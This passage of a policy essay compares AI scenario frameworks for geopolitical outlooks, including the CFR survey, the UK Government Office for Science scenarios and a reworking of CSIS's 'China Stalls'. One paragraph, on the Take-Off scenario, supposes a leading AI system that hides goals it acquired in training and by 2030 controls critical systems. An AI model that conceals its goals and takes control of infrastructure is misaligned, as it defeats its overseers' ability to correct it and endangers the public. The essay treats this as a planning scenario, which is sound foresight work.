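Respondents agreed much more about governance. More than 80 percent placed the world of 2035 in the less coherent half of the scale, and the median coherence score was 29 out of 100. Fewer than one in five placed it in Regulated Bipolarity or Inclusive Governance, the two more coherent scenarios. CFR had a good reason to keep governance as an axis, even though a team choosing axes by disagreement would have dropped it after this result. Governments can change the rules more easily than they can change who is able to build a model.

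The two axes also move together. More than 60 percent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would concentrate capabilities, and more than 70 percent thought it would make governance more coherent, which would push the world toward Regulated Bipolarity. On each axis, 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would push the world toward Contested Hegemony.

CFR left out the speed of progress. It told respondents to treat the frontier as whatever the best systems can do in 2035. A world with slightly better chatbots and a world with superintelligence could therefore fall in the same corner if the same number of actors could build the best system.

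The four worlds also leave out most of what a general outlook usually covers, including climate change, aging populations, Russia and government debt. The survey includes war between the United States and China as an event that could redirect AI. CFR also asked how AI could affect conflict, and respondents thought that AI in military systems would make great-power conflict more likely, but they did not have to weigh AI against the other causes of war.

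### Five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does include the speed of progress. It is built on six "critical uncertainties", each scored from 1 to 5:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and at which tasks it matches people
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries can build the best systems, and who can use them
- **Security:** whether AI stays under control and how much criminals and hostile states gain from it
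- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much they let it do unsupervised
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI replaces workers or helps them
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards or compete without limits

Six uncertainties produce far too many combinations to write up. For its first set, developed in 2023, the office used five uncertainties with two outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those that made no sense, and experts chose the final five by voting on a shortlist of 13. The 2026 set uses the same approach, with new evidence and a separate score for jobs.

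| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means systems much better than those of 2026, but the office may still have set the bottom of the scale too low. In Slow Burn, AI in 2030 still has limited ability to produce novel insights, yet an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture a month before the scenarios came out.

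In Take-Off, AI begins to automate AI research, and from 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually every mental task. The leading American companies merge into a partnership with the US government. Close allies get the partnership's newest systems several months late, and the public gets them several months after that. China has nationalized its AI sector and is not far behind, so both sides rush to deploy AI and neglect safety. Economic growth returns to the rates of the postwar boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system hides goals that it acquired during training and that its developers did not intend, and by 2030 it controls critical systems.

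AI is a separate driver in these scenarios. The office gives no probabilities and assumes that the British government does nothing new, because officials are meant to test their own policies against each future. That makes the scenarios useful for planning but bleaker than a forecast would be.

The scenarios cover other subjects mainly where they relate to AI. In Open Frontier, a conflict in East Asia matters because it cuts the supply of computing power. A general outlook would also cover how the conflict began, who won it and what happened to the rest of the region's trade. No scenario depends on climate change, migration or aging, so an official who plans flood defenses or pensions would need another publication.

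### The case for treating AI as one trend

AI changes the balance of power by making economies more productive, armies more effective or governments better at watching their citizens. General outlooks already cover these effects with other drivers, so a separate AI axis may count them twice.

Suppose a team builds four scenarios from two axes, American strength and the pace of AI. It considers a strong and a weak America equally likely, and fast and slow AI equally likely, but it believes the United States will be strong in 80 percent of the futures with fast AI and in only 20 percent of those with slow AI. Strong America with fast AI then has a 40 percent chance, as does weak America with slow AI. The two mixed futures have a 10 percent chance each, so half the team's scenarios cover only a fifth of the probability.

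This is a good reason to choose axes carefully, but it applies to almost any pair of large forces. CSIS's 2020 axes also overlapped, since a country's strength depended partly on its recovery from Covid-19. A team can also discard combinations that make no sense, as the Government Office for Science did, or make AI the axis and treat American strength as one of its results.

A general outlook also has to serve readers who disagree about AI. An AI axis gives both an enthusiast and a diplomat who thinks AGI is fifty years away a future they recognize. The diplomat may lose patience with a set in which half the futures depend on AGI, but readers do not have to find every scenario likely. If the outlook has no AI axis, all its scenarios rest on the author's own assumption about AI, which readers may never learn.

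Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman warn that relying on a single assumption about AI can lead to serious mistakes. According to a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, they ask whether progress will accelerate toward superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on putting AI to use. They arrive at eight "AI worlds". An essay on AI can cover eight scenarios, but they would leave little room for anything else in a report that also has to cover trade and climate.

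The most serious argument for treating AI as one trend is that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

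Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. If the comparison is right, AI could transform the world and still have only a moderate effect within the ten years that an outlook covers. A general outlook would then be more useful if it examined hospitals, ministries and armies instead of guessing at the next model's abilities.

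A team persuaded by Kapoor and colleagues could still use AI adoption as an axis, because nobody knows how fast organizations will change, and the answer could matter as much as the technology. Two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same capability score but different levels of unemployment. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth, where law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. It reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, where companies hand whole projects to AI.

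### The case for a separate axis

CSIS chose its axes in 2020 for their high impact and high uncertainty, and AI now seems to meet both criteria. In the survey that Aylward and colleagues wrote up, respondents were divided on whether AGI would arrive by 2036, with 58 percent expecting it.

However, a panel's split vote does not measure how uncertain its members are. A panel of 100 would split 58 to 42 if 58 members were sure that AGI will arrive and 42 were sure that it won't, even though none of them had any doubt. If all 100 instead thought that AGI had a 58 percent chance of arriving, they would all vote yes, and the panel would look certain.

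Asking each person for dates is more informative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports such estimates from 111 practitioners and policymakers. The median best guess for AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90 percent confident that it would arrive by 2040. If a best guess means even odds of arrival by that date, that respondent would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 50 and 90 percent. This leaves considerable doubt, though perhaps less than a vote of 58 to 42 suggests.

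Even when individual experts are confident, disagreement among them should still make a planner uncertain. If 58 experts are sure of one thing and 42 are sure of the opposite, a planner who can't tell which group is right has reason to doubt both. The CFR survey is better evidence of uncertainty than the AGI vote, because its respondents disagreed about who will have frontier AI and also had little confidence in their own answers.

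AI's impact is harder to establish. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that AI will probably have a great influence on geopolitics, but that this depends on how the technology develops. If larger models keep improving at predictable rates, he writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and would transform geopolitics. By contrast, Trisha Ray told the Atlantic Council that AI as currently used was not yet transformational, and Kapoor and colleagues expect a transformation at the pace at which institutions change.

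Disagreement about a driver's impact should not automatically disqualify it. Suppose half of a panel thinks AI will decide which country leads the world in 2035, and the other half thinks it will add a little to economic growth. A team that averages these views will record AI as a medium-impact trend and leave it off the grid, although nobody on the panel holds the average view. The size of AI's effect is then one of the team's greatest uncertainties, so it should probably be the axis.

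For a ten-year outlook, "How much will AI have changed economies and armies by 2035?" would be a better axis than whether AGI exists. It covers both the technology and its adoption, and it avoids arguments over the definition of AGI. But it overlaps more with national power, so the team would have to work harder to avoid counting effects twice. There is a good case for making AI an axis, mainly because of this wider uncertainty and only slightly because of the vote about AGI.

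### "China Stalls" with slow and rapid AI

Authors who want to keep both of their axes can run each scenario again with different assumptions about AI. "China Stalls", in which aging, debt and American restrictions hold China back, is a good candidate because Alterman does not mention how fast AI advances.

If progress is slow, AI does little for productivity and most of Alterman's conclusions stand, with the main change in technology. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, companies compete on price and practical uses, which favors China's factories and energy supply. The office thinks slow progress makes China more likely to overtake the United States in AI. A ban on the newest chips also hurts China less when the newest models are only slightly better than the old ones. China could therefore take the lead in AI even if its economy stalls.

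Rapid AI progress could weaken the argument from demography. The population figures CSIS cites imply that China will have about half as many working-age people in the early 2070s as it had around 2010. To keep total output constant, each worker would have to produce twice as much, which requires productivity growth of a little over 1 percent a year for sixty years. Capable AI could plausibly supply much of that growth.

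AI would do less for demand. China's old growth model depended on borrowing to build homes and infrastructure, and it reached its limit in 2021, when housing demand peaked, according to CSIS's *China's Economic Transition*. AI would not restore that demand, and workers who lose their jobs to it buy less. In Transformation Economy, lost wages cancel almost all of the growth that Britain had expected from AI. China could avoid this by giving households more of the gains, but Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, in a comment on the CSIS scenario, doubts that China's political system can change course sharply.

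China's standing also depends on who else has the technology. In the article by Aylward and colleagues, the economists Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin calculate that China's economy would pass America's in 2041 if the growth rates of 2025 continued. Suppose this means that China grows 2.5 percentage points faster each year. If AI adds one point to China's growth alone, the date moves forward to about 2036. If it adds one point to American growth alone, the date moves back to about 2052. If both countries gain a point, the date stays at 2041, however impressive the technology is. The rapid case therefore needs two versions:

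| Conclusion of "China Stalls" | Slow AI | Rapid AI, China keeps pace | Rapid AI, the US controls the best systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth fades | Holds | Probably fails, if households can spend | Holds relative to the United States |
| Other countries admire China less | Holds | Depends on whether job losses cause unrest | Holds |
| China lends less abroad | Holds | Mostly holds | Holds |
| China must choose its military capabilities more carefully | Holds | Fails, because it has more money | Partly holds, but military AI comes first |
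| China falls behind India | May hold | Doubtful | Unclear, since India also lacks the best systems |

The conclusion about lending is the most robust. Chinese lending collapsed between 2016 and 2021, while China's economy was still growing, and Sri Lanka and Zambia have since defaulted on Chinese loans. Better AI in China would not make such borrowers much more likely to repay.

The military conclusion changes most and probably matters most to American planners. Alterman expects a tight budget to limit what China can do. But in Take-Off, even a small lead in AI could leave a rival defenseless against cyberattacks, so governments take greater risks to avoid falling behind. A stalled China in that world would be poorer than Alterman's rival superpower but possibly more dangerous.

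Alterman's comparison with India changes because it rests partly on India's larger population, which is worth less if AI can do much of the work. Brandt and Segal also report that CFR's respondents expect white-collar work to suffer most, including the information technology and back-office services in which India specializes. India would still have the Gulf investment and American goodwill that Alterman mentions.

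Reworking a scenario in this way can also count AI twice. Alterman's forecast of weak productivity may already allow for some progress in AI, and an editor who added the full effect of rapid AI would count that progress again. The editor could add only the difference if Alterman first stated what pace of AI progress the original scenario assumes.
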